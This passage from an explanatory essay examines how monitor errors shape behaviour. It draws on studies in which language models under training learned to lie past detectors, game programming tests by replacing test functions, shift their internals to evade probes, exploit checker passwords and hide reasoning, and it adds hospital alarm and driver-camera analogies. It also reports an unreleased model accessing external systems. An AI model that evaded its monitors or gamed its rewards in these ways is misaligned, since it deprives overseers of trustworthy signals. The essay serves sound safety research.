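A developer can raise the hit rate without building a better detector by lowering the score at which the detector flags an answer, but the detector then flags more truthful answers too. The table applies Cundy and Gleave's rates to 60,000 lies and 60,000 truthful answers, close to the number in their training data.

| False-alarm rate allowed | Hit rate | Lies missed | Truthful answers flagged |
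|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | About 68% | 19,200 | 60 |
| 1% | About 91% | 5,400 | 600 |
| More than 10% | More than 99% | Fewer than 600 | More than 6,000 |

With a false alarm rate of 0.1%, on-policy training could produce either an honest model or one that evaded the detector, and with a weak KL penalty the model mostly lied. At 1%, the model stayed largely honest. A developer who insisted on 60 false alarms instead of 600 could therefore inadvertently train a model to evade the detector. The 0.1% figure is approximate because the researchers set the threshold on about 300 examples, too few to measure such a low rate.

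In this dataset, the extra 540 false alarms would hardly matter to reviewers who already had tens of thousands of real lies to check. But half the answers were lies, and in most real settings lies would be much rarer. Suppose only 1% of 120,000 answers were lies. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, reviewers would get 816 real alarms and about 119 false ones, so 13% of alarms would be false. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, they would get 1,092 real alarms and 1,188 false ones, so 52% would be false.

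Reviewers would probably prefer the first setting, and a manager who judged the detector by the share of alarms that were false would choose it too. Cundy and Gleave note that developers have a financial reason to keep false alarms low. The experiment did not test training data in which lies were rare, so the tipping point could be different with such data.

The same trade-off applies after training. One model lied in 93% of its answers, and almost all of those lies scored below the threshold used in its training. Many still scored well above typical truthful answers, so a lower threshold could have caught them, but it would also have raised more false alarms. For the off-policy model, which was truthful 85% of the time, a lower threshold would have flagged many honest answers.

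### What if the model pays for the false alarms?

In the main experiment, false alarms did not lower the model's reward, because the reviewer saw that the flagged answers were truthful and they still earned 1. The mistakes took up the developer's reviewing time instead. This made f in the basic condition effectively zero, however many truthful answers the detector flagged, so these results do not show what would happen if the model were penalized for false alarms.

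A smaller experiment in the paper's appendix addresses this. Cundy and Gleave removed the reviewer, so every flagged answer earned −1, even if it was truthful. Developers might well be tempted to do the same to avoid reviewing flagged answers. With 60,000 lies, 60,000 truthful answers, a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, they would avoid 48,600 reviews.

The results were similar to those of the main experiment at hit rates from 50% to 90%. Most answers were truthful at hit rates of 80% to 90%, but lying increased again above 90%, where the detector also flagged many more truthful answers.

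The average rewards do not explain this, because they still strongly favor telling the truth. At a hit rate of 99% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, a truthful answer earns 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 on average, while a lie that ignores the detector earns 2 − 2.97 = −0.97.

Cundy and Gleave suggest that the punished false alarms gave the reward model extra information about what the detector reacted to. They point out that if the detector caught every lie but also flagged some truthful answers, the best strategy would be to tell the truth while avoiding the trigger. That would be harmless in itself, as it is when the careful driver replaces one long look in the mirror with several short ones. But if the detector misses even a few lies, what the model learns from false alarms could also help it lie.

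This comes close to directly testing whether false alarms teach evasion, but the evidence is limited. Cundy and Gleave call the results preliminary. They single out one model, trained at a hit rate of 95%, that lied much more than the others, but a single unusual run could be due to chance. Researchers could test their explanation by holding the hit rate constant and varying only how many truthful answers the model was punished for.

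### The same score for honest work and for cheating

A developer with no independent record of when the model lies might take falling detector scores during training as a sign of success. Zhou and Tao tested how reliable these scores are.

They trained the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 400 programming problems. Each problem had one visible test, which determined the model's reward, and two tests hidden from the model. An answer counted as cheating if it passed the visible test but failed a hidden one. The most common cheat was to write code that worked only for the visible test.

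A model can decide on that cheat without working through the problem. Two of the monitors therefore estimated how early in its reasoning the model settled on its answer, and an early decision lowered the reward. One monitor checked five points in the reasoning and the other checked one. On earlier examples, each scored a randomly chosen cheating answer higher than a randomly chosen honest one about three-quarters of the time.

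Zhou and Tao ran the training three times with each monitor, changing only the random seed. At the end they examined 128 answers from each run.

| Monitor | Run | Median score | Cheating answers | Answers that passed every test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five points | 1 | 0 | 15.6% | 42.2% |
| Five points | 2 | 0 | 93.8% | 0.8% |
| Five points | 3 | 0 | 88.3% | 3.1% |
| One point | 1 | 0 | 93.0% | 0.8% |
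| One point | 2 | 0 | 13.3% | 30.5% |
| One point | 3 | 0 | 9.4% | 34.4% |

The median score was zero in every run, whether about a tenth of the answers were cheats or nearly all. Average scores were no more useful. With the one-point monitor, the run with 93% cheating averaged 0.02, while the two runs with much less cheating averaged 0.13 and 0.15, so a developer who kept the model with the lowest average would have chosen the one that cheated most.

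In a run without a monitor, 98% of answers were cheats, so monitoring may have helped reduce cheating in the three better runs. But three runs with each monitor are too few to estimate how often either outcome occurs. The better runs might also have deteriorated with more training, since one of the other runs shifted to cheating only at step 96 of 120. Some of the 9% to 16% may not have been cheating, because an honest but faulty program can pass the visible test and fail a hidden one.

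Two features of the design made a misleading score more likely. The penalty depended on how an answer's score compared with the scores of other answers to the same problem, so a group of answers with equal scores received no penalty. The KL pull was also very weak, and Cundy and Gleave likewise found evasion common when it was weak. Other designs might give more informative scores, but a developer would still need something like the hidden tests to check whether they did.

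A third monitor, a probe, failed because the training software read it at a different position in the response from the one where the researchers had validated it. Its score there was almost zero from the start, although between 95% and 97% of answers in those runs were cheats. The scores looked as reassuring as the other monitors' scores, but the model hadn't learned to evade the probe, which had never worked in those runs.

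### What AI companies say they do

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper endorsed by Geoffrey Hinton, Ilya Sutskever and others, said that the ability to monitor a model's reasoning may be fragile. It urged developers to consider how their training decisions might affect that ability.

In *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, OpenAI says it aims not to let the reward depend on the chain of thought, because a model could learn to leave out incriminating thoughts while still misbehaving. The company also disclosed that it accidentally broke this policy while training several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. A new automated system found the errors. OpenAI detected no clear loss of monitorability, but said it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

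*A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, from the safety research group Redwood Research, mostly agrees. The reviewer judged that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the concern the accident would otherwise have caused. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the scoring model that could see the reasoning graded 1.5% of the training responses. Access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the scores it gave.

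The remaining concern is rare cases. Suppose a model mentioned a harmful goal in one of every 1,000 affected responses and lost reward each time. Overall, that would be about 15 responses per million, too few for OpenAI's general measures to pick up. But companies train on such a large scale that even this might teach the model to stop mentioning the goal. Redwood's reviewer considered such a harmful effect plausible but unlikely, at perhaps 3%.

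Anthropic has made the same kind of mistake. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* says that the reasoning of three Anthropic models, Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, was exposed in 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes. It argues that such incidents can hide evidence of misbehaviour and that later models may inherit the problem. It adds that Anthropic's risk report relied little on reading the models' reasoning, so protecting that reasoning had not been a top priority.

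Monitoring a model's reasoning during training is different from grading it, because a monitor that only alerts staff does not directly reward the model for evading detection. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI expanded its chain-of-thought monitoring after an unreleased model accessed external systems during internal testing.

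OpenAI's rule covers grading the reasoning, so it would not forbid a penalty based on the model's answers, like the one in Cundy and Gleave's experiment. But Redwood's reviewer notes that training on outputs can also change the chain of thought, and thinks this may well matter more than the small amount of accidental grading of the reasoning.

OpenAI now expects monitoring to become harder even without such mistakes. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) call monitorability a core part of the company's safety cases, its arguments that a system is safe enough to train or use. They found that better base models can do more without writing out their reasoning, and that reinforcement learning can increase models' control over what they write, though both abilities are imperfect measures of monitorability. In *How AI systems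 are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute also reports from its tests of unreleased models that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

Some of the damage may be reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) reports that an extra stage of training made three deliberately degraded models easier to monitor, including one that had learned to hide its reasoning from a monitor. The extra stage rewards reasoning that is informative about the model's answer. It uses no monitor, so it gives the model no new detector to evade. But a model can still cheat when its reasoning reveals the cheating, so someone has to act on that information.

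## Does the number of false alarms matter more than their pattern?

The Llama model could learn to lie undetected because the lies its detector missed had something in common. Wong and colleagues tested monitors whose errors follow no pattern. They trained the small Qwen model on three tasks, each with a loophole that the model found without prompting, and ran every version of the training ten times, each time with the data in a different order.

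In the programming task, the model could cheat by replacing the tests. In a medical task, it answered patients' questions and earned half marks for agreeing with a patient's wrong guess. In a biography task, it could raise its score by filling the text with invented facts. Most of the comparisons come from the programming task, where a run counted as a failure if cheats came to outnumber correct answers or if the answers degenerated.

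### Monitors with random errors

The researchers could run the real tests on every program, so they knew which ones were cheats. They built artificial monitors by reversing a random 10%, 30% or 50% of these true labels. A monitor with 30% of its labels reversed catches 70% of cheats and flags 30% of honest attempts, whatever the model writes.

Most runs with the real monitors, a probe and an LLM judge, ended in cheating. The artificial monitors with 90% and 70% accuracy matched or outperformed real monitors of equal or higher accuracy, both in preventing cheating and in how many problems the model could solve afterwards. The table shows each monitor's error rates. The real monitors' rates come from a test, run before training, on examples of cheating and honest programs.

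| Monitor | Accuracy | Hit rate (h) | False-alarm rate (f) | h − f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 90% | 90% | 10% | 0.80 |
| Random errors | 70% | 70% | 30% | 0.40 |
| Probe | 76% | 51% | 9.6% | 0.41 |
| LLM judge | 86% | 67% | 3.5% | 0.64 |

The judge caught almost the same share of cheats as the 70% monitor and raised about a ninth as many false alarms, yet it did no better. During training, the model learned to write cheats that the judge passed, which it could not have done against a monitor with random errors. In the three runs that the researchers examined for this, the judge's accuracy fell by 43%.

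The comparison with the probe is less clear, because the 70% monitor also caught more cheats to begin with (70% against 51%). The artificial monitors' misses and false alarms were both unpredictable, and most of the evasion Wong and colleagues describe involves misses. The experiment is good evidence that the pattern of a monitor's errors can matter more than their number, but it does not show what unpredictable false alarms would do if the misses still followed a pattern.

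### What the average rewards predict

Wong and colleagues explain the success of the 90% monitor with a short calculation. A cheat that the monitor misses earns the full 3.5 points, and one that it flags loses 3 and keeps 0.5. The average cheat therefore earns

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8.

When cheating spreads, the model solves about 35% of problems honestly. An honest attempt then earns 0.35 × 3.5 + 0.65 × 0.5 = 1.55 on average. False alarms on a tenth of attempts reduce this to about 1.25, which is still more than cheating earns.

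The paper does not repeat this calculation for the 70% monitor, but the same rewards give 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 3.5 = 1.4 for a cheat and 1.55 − 0.9 = 0.65 for an honest attempt. The expected reward for cheating is about twice as high, so the model should have cheated in more of these runs. Wong and colleagues report that cheating did increase as the artificial monitors became less accurate. The 70% monitor could still match the real monitors because most runs with the real monitors ended in cheating.

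If s is the share of problems that the model solves honestly, honest work pays better when

1 − s < h − f.

This is the basic condition for the van driver, with F = 3 and b = 3(1 − s), the extra reward from a sure pass. At s = 0.35, the left-hand side is 0.65. The 90% monitor easily satisfies the condition, the judge falls just short, and the probe and the 70% monitor fall far short. A developer with only these figures would have expected the judge to prevent much more cheating than the 70% monitor.

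The condition also suggests why easier problems help, since a model has less to gain from cheating on a problem it can solve. Without a monitor, the model cheated in every run on the standard problems but in only 60% of runs on the easiest set. Training twice as long on the easy set made almost no difference, so the easier problems did not just delay the cheating.

### Two judges with the same error rates

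The researchers also compared four language models as judges, all with the same instructions. Two of them, Qwen3 235B and GLM 5.1, performed almost identically beforehand. Both caught 67% of cheats, with false-alarm rates of 3.5% and 4.2%.

Models trained under GLM solved 19.4% of new problems when the loophole was closed, compared with 12.7% under Qwen, and they cheated less. GLM is the more capable model, and its accuracy fell less during training. Counting errors on a fixed set of examples could not have predicted this difference. Wong and colleagues say the result needs testing with more judges.

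Letting the judges reason before giving a score made Qwen more accurate at the end of training but GLM less accurate. A developer also cannot safely rely on a different judge to check for evasion afterwards. When the model had learned to evade Qwen, the accuracy of three judges it had not been trained against fell by between 30% and 34%.

### Why more false alarms can go with less cheating

The number of false alarms also depends on the monitor's threshold. Wong and colleagues tried three thresholds for the probe on the programming task, aiming for false-alarm rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. They set the thresholds using examples of deceptive text unrelated to programming, and the rates on programs were very different from these targets.

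| Intended false-alarm rate | Actual false-alarm rate | Hit rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 13% | 67% |
| 5% | 9.6% | 51% | 76% |
| 10% | 39.7% | 88% | 70% |

At the strictest setting, the probe almost never flagged an honest program, but it caught only 13% of cheats and did nothing to stop the cheating. A cheat still earned about 3.1 of a possible 3.5 points on average, so the model cheated without trying to evade the probe and took the occasional penalty.

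More sensitive monitor settings suppressed cheating better, even though they flagged many more honest programs. Wong and colleagues therefore recommend a high hit rate even when it comes with a high false-alarm rate. A developer choosing by accuracy would have picked the middle setting, because accuracy weights false alarms and missed cheats equally. But in training, a missed cheat earns full marks, so cheating becomes more common.

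A sensitive monitor also has a drawback, as it tends to come with more evasion of the probe. The researchers measured the size of the penalties, relative to the other rewards, in the first 20 steps of training. Cheating had not yet emerged, so nearly all of these penalties must have been for false alarms. Set-ups with larger early penalties had less cheating later, with a fairly strong correlation of −0.65. They also tended to produce more evasion, but this link was much weaker (a correlation of 0.24 in size).

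To detect that evasion, the researchers had the probe score the same text twice, once from the trained model's activations and once from the original model's. A lower score from the trained model's activations means that training changed the model's internals in a way that hides the text from the probe. Neither correlation isolates the effect of false alarms, because the set-ups with larger early penalties also caught more cheats or punished each one more heavily.

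### A run with nothing but false alarms

One run with the sensitive probe comes close to isolating the effect of false alarms. The model never cheated, so every flag was a false alarm. The probe flagged about 60% of responses at the start and almost none by the end of the 400 steps.

The programs had been honest throughout, but the model's activations had shifted. The researchers then tested the probe on a fixed set of cheats, using the model's activations from before and after this run. The probe caught 89% of the cheats with the earlier activations and 48% with the later ones.

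False alarms alone produced this trigger avoidance, and it would have hidden real cheating later, much as the van driver's still head hides phone use. A developer looking only at the output would have seen no cheating and hardly any alarms, and would have taken that for complete success.

It was a single run, so it shows that this can happen but not how often. A related experiment gives some support. Wong and colleagues trained a more accurate probe on cheats from three earlier runs of the programming task. When they repeated those runs with the new probe, the model neither cheated nor shifted its activations. In seven runs with the data in a new order, the new probe still suppressed cheating well, but the activations shifted at least as much as with the ordinary probe.

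### When the penalty is too heavy

The researchers varied the penalty from 1.5 to 6 points, where passing the tests earned 3. The light penalty did not reduce cheating. The heavy one worked better when the monitor either fired or didn't, but it caused problems when the penalty was *graded*, rising in proportion to the monitor's score. A graded penalty takes points from almost every response, including innocent ones.

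With a heavy graded penalty, 40% of the runs collapsed into wrong answers. This can happen when problems are so hard that none of the 16 attempts solves them. At the heaviest setting, the penalty is six times the score, so an honest but faulty program with a score of 0.3 earns 0.5 − 6 × 0.3 = −1.3. A one-line program that returns its input, with a score of 0.03, earns 0.5 − 6 × 0.03 = 0.32. Training therefore makes the useless program more likely, and after enough hard problems the model writes almost nothing else.

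In the example that Wong and colleagues show in detail, nearly all the flags were false alarms, and the model had stopped attempting the task. Such collapses occurred in only 12 of the project's 670 training runs, and two of those were related to how the researchers rewarded partly correct programs. The collapses were concentrated in set-ups where the monitor's penalties outweighed the reward for solving the problem.

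### Dropping flagged responses instead of penalising them

A developer can also leave flagged responses out of training. An honest answer that the monitor flags then doesn't train the model toward or away from giving similar answers, but the developer has still paid to generate a response that it doesn't use.

With the probes, dropping flagged responses prevented the shift in activations. It did not prevent cheating, because the model could still find the kinds of cheating that the probes had missed from the start. With the LLM judges, dropping flagged responses did not help.

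Cheating still spread in four of ten runs when Wong and colleagues simulated an error-free monitor by using the true labels to drop every cheat from training. They counted a program as a cheat only if it replaced the test function and failed the real tests. Programs that replaced the function but also solved the problem therefore stayed in training and earned full marks. The model learned to replace the function routinely, even on problems it could not solve, where doing so counted as cheating.

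A more sensitive monitor would also have dropped many of those correct programs. By the researchers' definition, these would have been false alarms, but useful ones, because the conduct they removed leads to cheating. A speed camera that sometimes flags drivers just under the limit has a similar effect. So whether extra false alarms help depends on which honest responses the monitor flags, as well as how many.

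### Flagging half of the honest answers

The medical task combined these lessons. The patients' questions came from an online advice site, and the researchers added a leading question to each one. Half suggested a correct diagnosis and half an incorrect one. Cheating meant agreeing with an incorrect diagnosis, which earned 0.5 points, while agreeing with the doctor's original reply earned 1 point.

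The first version of the probe flagged 10% of honest answers and 18% of cheats, and cheating did not fall. The improved version, which had a lower threshold, flagged 48% of honest answers and 75% of cheats. With it, cheating was 22.4 percentage points lower than in training without a monitor, and matched the level of a model trained with no loophole. The share of questions the model answered correctly fell by only 1.2 points.

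A false-alarm rate of 48% did little harm here, although it would be intolerable for van drivers. This was mainly because the improved version dropped flagged answers instead of penalising them, which left enough honest answers for the model to learn from. The researchers had also swapped the hardest questions for easier ones, so the lower threshold was not the only cause of the improvement, although they found that each change contributed. A more capable judge with a lower threshold and easier questions did slightly better than the probe, reducing cheating by 23.2 points with no loss of performance.

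The same approach largely failed with the probe on the biography task. The improved probe flagged 32% of honest biographies and reduced cheating by only 9 points. It had caught 68% of invented biographies in advance, but only about 30% of those the model produced once cheating began to spread. Lowering a threshold helps only if new cheats still resemble the ones the monitor can detect. An improved judge reduced cheating by 86 points. About 32% of the claims in the biographies then matched the reference text, compared with 11% without a monitor and 23% before training.

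All these results come from one 4-billion-parameter model that did not write out its reasoning. The researchers knew each loophole in advance and could label every response. They also used examples from the medical and biography tasks to choose the thresholds. A developer who does not know what the cheating will look like cannot measure the hit rate, so they cannot tell whether a lower threshold is catching more cheats or only flagging more honest work.

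### Learning from answer checkers that make mistakes

There is more research on how well models learn when the program that checks their answers is sometimes wrong. Here a false alarm is a correct answer that the program rejects, and a miss is a wrong answer that it accepts.

If the errors are random, a correct answer earns h − f more than a wrong one on average, where h is now the share of wrong answers the checker rejects and f is the share of correct answers it rejects. Gupta and Joshi show that the useful part of the training signal is proportional to this difference, which statisticians call Youden's index. A checker that is right 70% of the time for both kinds of answer leaves 40% of the signal, so the model should still learn in the right direction, but more slowly.

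*Rate or Fate?* (2026) develops this argument mathematically and tests it on a 3-billion-parameter model learning to program. As Egashira and colleagues summarise its theory, training collapses if the index is below zero, but perfect learning is possible at any value above zero. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports consistent results, in which noisy but informative checkers mainly affected how fast models learned. Lv and colleagues (2025) found little loss even when 40% of the marks were reversed at random, though Cai and colleagues (2025) found a larger effect.

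This looks more optimistic than the calculation for Wong and colleagues' 70% monitor, where cheating earned twice the reward of honest work. In the checker studies with random errors, the model has no shortcut. A wrong answer has no advantage over a right one, so *b* is zero and any h − f above zero is enough. Keeping a model honest takes a much larger h − f when it can pass every test by replacing the test function.

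Models can also improve for reasons unrelated to the checker. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) cites a finding that completely random rewards greatly raised scores on a mathematics test, because of a bias in the training algorithm. A good final score therefore does not prove that a model has learned from its checker.

Real checkers rarely make random errors. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* notes that when language models are used as checkers, their errors depend on things like the order of the answers and the wording of the instructions. Egashira and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues in which such checkers were more accurate than fixed rules on a set of existing answers. However, they were also easier for a model in training to exploit, and training with them produced worse models.

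### Predictable rejections and predictable passes

To separate the effect of pattern from that of number, Egashira and colleagues trained two models on long sums with decimals and added errors to an otherwise perfect checker. The table shows how often the trained models answered new sums correctly. Before training, both models got about one in five or fewer right.

| Checker's errors | Alarm term | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
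|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | Random false alarms | 84.1% | 80% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formula marker | Systematic false alarms | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | Random misses | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Systematic misses | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Systematic misses | 0.6% | 2.0% |

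Predictable misses did far more damage than random ones. With "python" as the password, the models wrote imitation computer code that ended in an arbitrary number. The starting error rate predicted the outcome poorly. In another test, the checker accepted wrong answers that were close enough to the right one. Halving the accepted range to cover only answers on one side of the right one reduced errors at the start but made the results worse, probably because the models learned to guess consistently too high or too low.

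When the password "python" worked only 80% of the time, the models learned slowly but no longer collapsed completely. When it worked half the time, they stopped using it and learned almost as well as with a perfect checker.

Predictable false alarms did little harm here, and they harmed OLMo less than random ones did. A model can learn to avoid a formula marker, after which the checker grades it accurately, but it cannot avoid random rejections. Predictability did not always help, since OLMo reached only 84.6% when the checker rejected correct answers that lacked the marker.

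In the most extreme version, the checker rejected every correct answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo added repetitive English words to its answers, which made the language-detection software misidentify the language. Both models then improved at arithmetic, although learning took longer. This is pure trigger avoidance, and it was harmless because the language of an answer doesn't affect whether the sum is right.

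Egashira and colleagues then combined the two kinds of error. The checker still rejected answers in English, but it accepted any other answer that contained "Certainly". Switching to Chinese kept Qwen from using the English password, so the false alarms in effect protected it from the loophole, and it learned arithmetic after a delay. OLMo collapsed completely with the same checker, although "Certainly" alone had only held it back.

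## Which changes to monitoring bring behaviour back to the hazard?

Egashira and colleagues could choose exactly which mistakes their checker made. A hospital or fleet manager has less control over a monitor's errors, but can still change how often it flags something, what happens after a flag, and what else counts as evidence of safety. Most of the evidence on these changes comes from hospitals that tried to reduce the number of alarms. Nurses respond to these alarms rather than being monitored by them, so the evidence shows how to reduce false alarms and how this affects patients, but not whether monitored people or AI models stop avoiding the trigger.

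### Fewer needless alarms

Attaching a sensor properly prevents false readings without hiding real emergencies. Widening the alarm limits or delaying the alarm also prevents false alarms, but it silences some real ones.

Most hospital programmes combined several changes. At Boston Medical Center, staff replaced patients' electrodes every 24 hours and slightly widened some alarm limits, according to ECRI's *Getting a Handle on Telemetry Alarms*. The newborn unit in *Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit* widened its oxygen limits from 90–95% to 86–97%, doubled the alarm delay to 20 seconds and tried a new sensor. *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient* (Sowan, Gomez and colleagues, 2016) describes a heart and transplant intensive care unit that switched off ten types of alarm and retrained its nurses. The Iranian unit in *Effectiveness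 of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* relied on training in skin preparation, electrodes and alarm settings.

| Unit | Alarms before | Alarms after | Patient outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 87,823 a week | 9,967 a week | Resuscitation calls fell 50% |
| Newborn | 14 per patient-hour (brief oxygen alarms) | 5 per patient-hour | Time in target oxygen range stayed at 50% |
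| Heart and transplant | 87.9 per patient-day | 59.2 per patient-day | None reported |
| Iranian | 552 false alarms in 100 hours | 255 in 100 hours | None reported |

Alarms fell in every unit, but only the Boston hospital reported a gain in safety. Fierce Healthcare's *Monitor adjustments reduce alarm fatigue at Boston hospital* reports that resuscitation calls fell by 50% and that no harm resulted from missed heart problems. The pilot lasted six weeks on one unit, so there may have been too few resuscitation calls to rule out chance as the cause of the drop.

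Staff did not necessarily trust the remaining alarms more. In the newborn unit, 84% of staff said before the changes that frequent alarms made people distrust alarms and ignore them or turn them off. Afterwards, 91% said so, a difference that could be due to chance. Nurses' attitudes in the heart and transplant unit also hardly changed. More than 90% of the reduction in alarms there came from alarm types the hospital had switched off, while oxygen alarms became slightly more frequent.

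Staff can also answer a larger share of alarms without answering more of the ones that need action. Shanmugham, Strawderman and colleagues (2018), in *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings*, had 30 nurses and assistants look after mannequins in a simulator. Half of them faced 18 alarms, and the others faced 11 because the researchers had removed seven that needed no action. The first group addressed 69% of its alarms (about 12), and the second addressed 87% (9 or 10). Only eight alarms in either version needed action, so the first group could have addressed all eight and skipped only harmless ones. In the Iranian unit, the share of effective responses rose from 39% to 47%, while their number fell from 270 to 245.

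Some changes may do harm. *Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions* (Paine, Goel and colleagues) describes a randomised trial in a recovery room that lowered the oxygen alarm limit from 90% to 85%. Alarms fell by 61%, but patients had significantly more episodes of truly low oxygen, perhaps because nurses who heard an alarm at 90% could act before the level fell further. The review covered eight studies of ways to reduce alarms and called wider limits and alarm delays "promising but still unproven".

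The review *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* (Ferreira, Carrajola and Catalão, 2026) links combined programmes to safer monitoring. But another review, *Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units* (Ong, Vidanes and colleagues, 2026), found little direct evidence about how well staff watch over patients.

More sensitive alarms do not reliably help either. *Do higher alarm thresholds for arterial blood pressure* compared 4,222 operations before and after a hospital set its low-pressure alarms to sound earlier. The average proportion of low-pressure readings did not change, although patients were 16% less likely to have any reading below a mean pressure of 65. Low pressure became more frequent in operations where it was already common. The researchers suggest that anaesthetists may have disabled an alarm that now sounded too often.

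Dartmouth's hospital in New Hampshire added monitoring for patients after surgery but set wide alarm limits. According to APSF (2012), a newsletter on anaesthesia safety, the alarm sounded only if oxygen saturation fell below 80% or the heart rate left the range of 50 to 140 beats per minute. A 90% oxygen limit would be far more sensitive. *Research and clinical implications of emerging evidence* cites a study in which 37% of surgical patients fell to 90%, many of them in no immediate danger.

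Dartmouth reported in 2010 that rescue calls fell from 3.4 to 1.2 per 1,000 patient days and transfers to intensive care from 5.6 to 2.9. Taenzer, Pyke and colleagues later corrected the unit from discharges to patient days in *Impact of Pulse Oximetry Surveillance on Rescue*. When the hospital extended the system, outcomes improved on surgical units but not on medical ones. These patients had gained a monitor, so the results show that a quiet monitor can be useful but don't show whether quietening a noisy one makes patients safer.

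The strongest evidence on harm comes from bed and chair alarms that sound when a frail patient gets up. In *Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment*, Pu, Stephen and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 18 Australian wards to use fewer of these alarms or none, starting on staggered dates. A committee had decided beforehand that the alarms would be worth their drawbacks only if they prevented at least 2 falls per 1,000 bed days.

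With fewer alarms, wards had an estimated 0.22 more falls per 1,000 bed days, and the upper confidence limit was just below the committee's margin. With no alarms, the estimate was 0.90 more falls and the upper limit was 3.68, so the trial could not rule out a serious increase. Wards told to reduce alarms met their target in only 22 of 45 monthly records, which would have made any effect harder to detect.

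For a monitored driver, the benefit of fewer false alarms depends on how many more real hazards the monitor misses. Suppose the van's camera waits before flagging a turned head, and this cuts the false-alarm rate from 0.4 to 0.1 and the hit rate from 0.8 to 0.6. Careful driving then yields −5 and careless driving −20, a wider gap than before. If the hit rate fell to 0.3, careless driving would also yield −5, and the driver would have no reason to be careful. Strict thresholds had the same drawback in the experiments on language models.

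Better sensors avoid this trade-off. For a chatbot that refuses too much, the nearest equivalent is training it on data matched to its refusal triggers, although more attacks also succeeded when the data matched the triggers most closely.

### Alarms that state how likely the hazard is

A monitor can also sort its alarms by how likely they are to be real. In the imaginary fleet, 90 of the 585 camera alarms were real. If ignoring a real alarm is five times as bad as answering a false one, answering is worthwhile only when more than one alarm in six (about 17%) is real. Only 15% are real overall, so a manager who can't tell the alarms apart should ignore them all. But suppose the software can label 120 of the alarms "likely", 60 of them real, and the other 465 "possible", 30 of them real. The manager can then answer only the likely ones and catch two-thirds of the dangerous trips that the camera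 flagged.

This helps only if the labels separate real alarms from false ones. In *The message matters*, people searched images for cancer using software prompts. The prompts described a cancer as "present" in some experiments and "likely" in others, but people reported just as many nonexistent cancers with either word. Every prompt in a given experiment used the same word, so the word could not help people tell correct prompts from incorrect ones.

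Telling people how reliable a system is can make their decisions worse. *Increasing transparency of computer-aided detection impairs decision-making in visual search* compared people who knew how accurate their cancer-detection software was with people who did not. Those who knew reported more non-existent cancers than the others when the software was 33% or 66% accurate, and about as many when it was 83% accurate. In Manzey and colleagues' simulated chemical plant, by contrast, students who had practised with the alarms and seen their true reliability figures mostly ignored the least reliable alarms. Neither cancer experiment gave each prompt its own likelihood, so they provide only indirect evidence about graded alarms.

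Grading penalties by how likely a violation is doesn't change how many false alarms a monitored agent gets, but it can reduce the penalty for each one. A company could charge a driver 50 for a likely violation and 5 for a possible one. This protects careful drivers if mirror checks usually count as "possible", but it also reduces the charge for careless drivers if lowering the phone gets them rated "possible" too. A heavy graded penalty can also make an agent give up on the task, as some of Wong and colleagues' models did.

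### Review before penalty

If a person checks each flag before it counts, a false alarm that the reviewer recognises has no consequences for the driver. The driver then has no reason to stop checking the mirror when the camera flags mirror checks. The false alarms are as frequent and predictable as before, but the company's reviewers now have to spend time on them.

In the earlier example, careful driving lost 20 a round to false alarms, while careless driving with a still head broke even. With perfect review, careful driving also breaks even, so a careful driver who keeps their head still loses 5 for no benefit.

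Review removes an honest agent's reason to avoid the trigger, but it does not help the detector catch what it misses. A careless driver still has a reason to avoid the trigger, because reviewers see only what the camera flags. In Cundy and Gleave's main experiment, review spared honest answers any penalty, yet a model trained against a poor detector still lied almost all the time.

At two minutes a clip, reviewing the fleet's 585 flags would take 19.5 hours, including 16.5 hours on harmless trips, so safer driving would hardly reduce the work. A company could save time by reviewing only flags that would change someone's bonus. In model training, leaving out flagged responses takes less work than reviewing them, but it also discards honest ones.

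Reviewers respond to false alarms too. When 85% of the clips are harmless, they may start dismissing clips without looking properly, which would spare careless drivers as well as careful ones and remove the deterrent. If a reviewer instead approves every flag, careful drivers are as badly off as before.

Experts who checked alarms for research, as in the West African air traffic system and Lawless's hospital study, often rejected most of them. They were not deciding whether to punish anyone, so their figures do not show how often a company's reviewers would overturn a flag. A low overturn rate is also hard to interpret alone, because it could mean that the monitor is accurate or that reviewers uphold whatever it flags. A company could tell which by mixing clips known to be harmless in with the flagged ones and counting how many of them the reviewers clear.

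### Explanation and appeal

An appeal also lets a person overrule the monitor, but only after the agent has been penalised and has objected. Suppose appealing takes effort worth 10 and succeeds 60% of the time. A driver who appeals a false flag then loses 10 + 0.4 × 50 = 30 on average, instead of the full penalty of 50. If only one appeal in ten succeeds, the average loss is 10 + 0.9 × 50 = 55, which is more than the penalty itself. Drivers should then stop appealing, and false alarms harm them as much as if no appeal existed. The Amazon contractor who called the appeals process futile seems to have been in this position.

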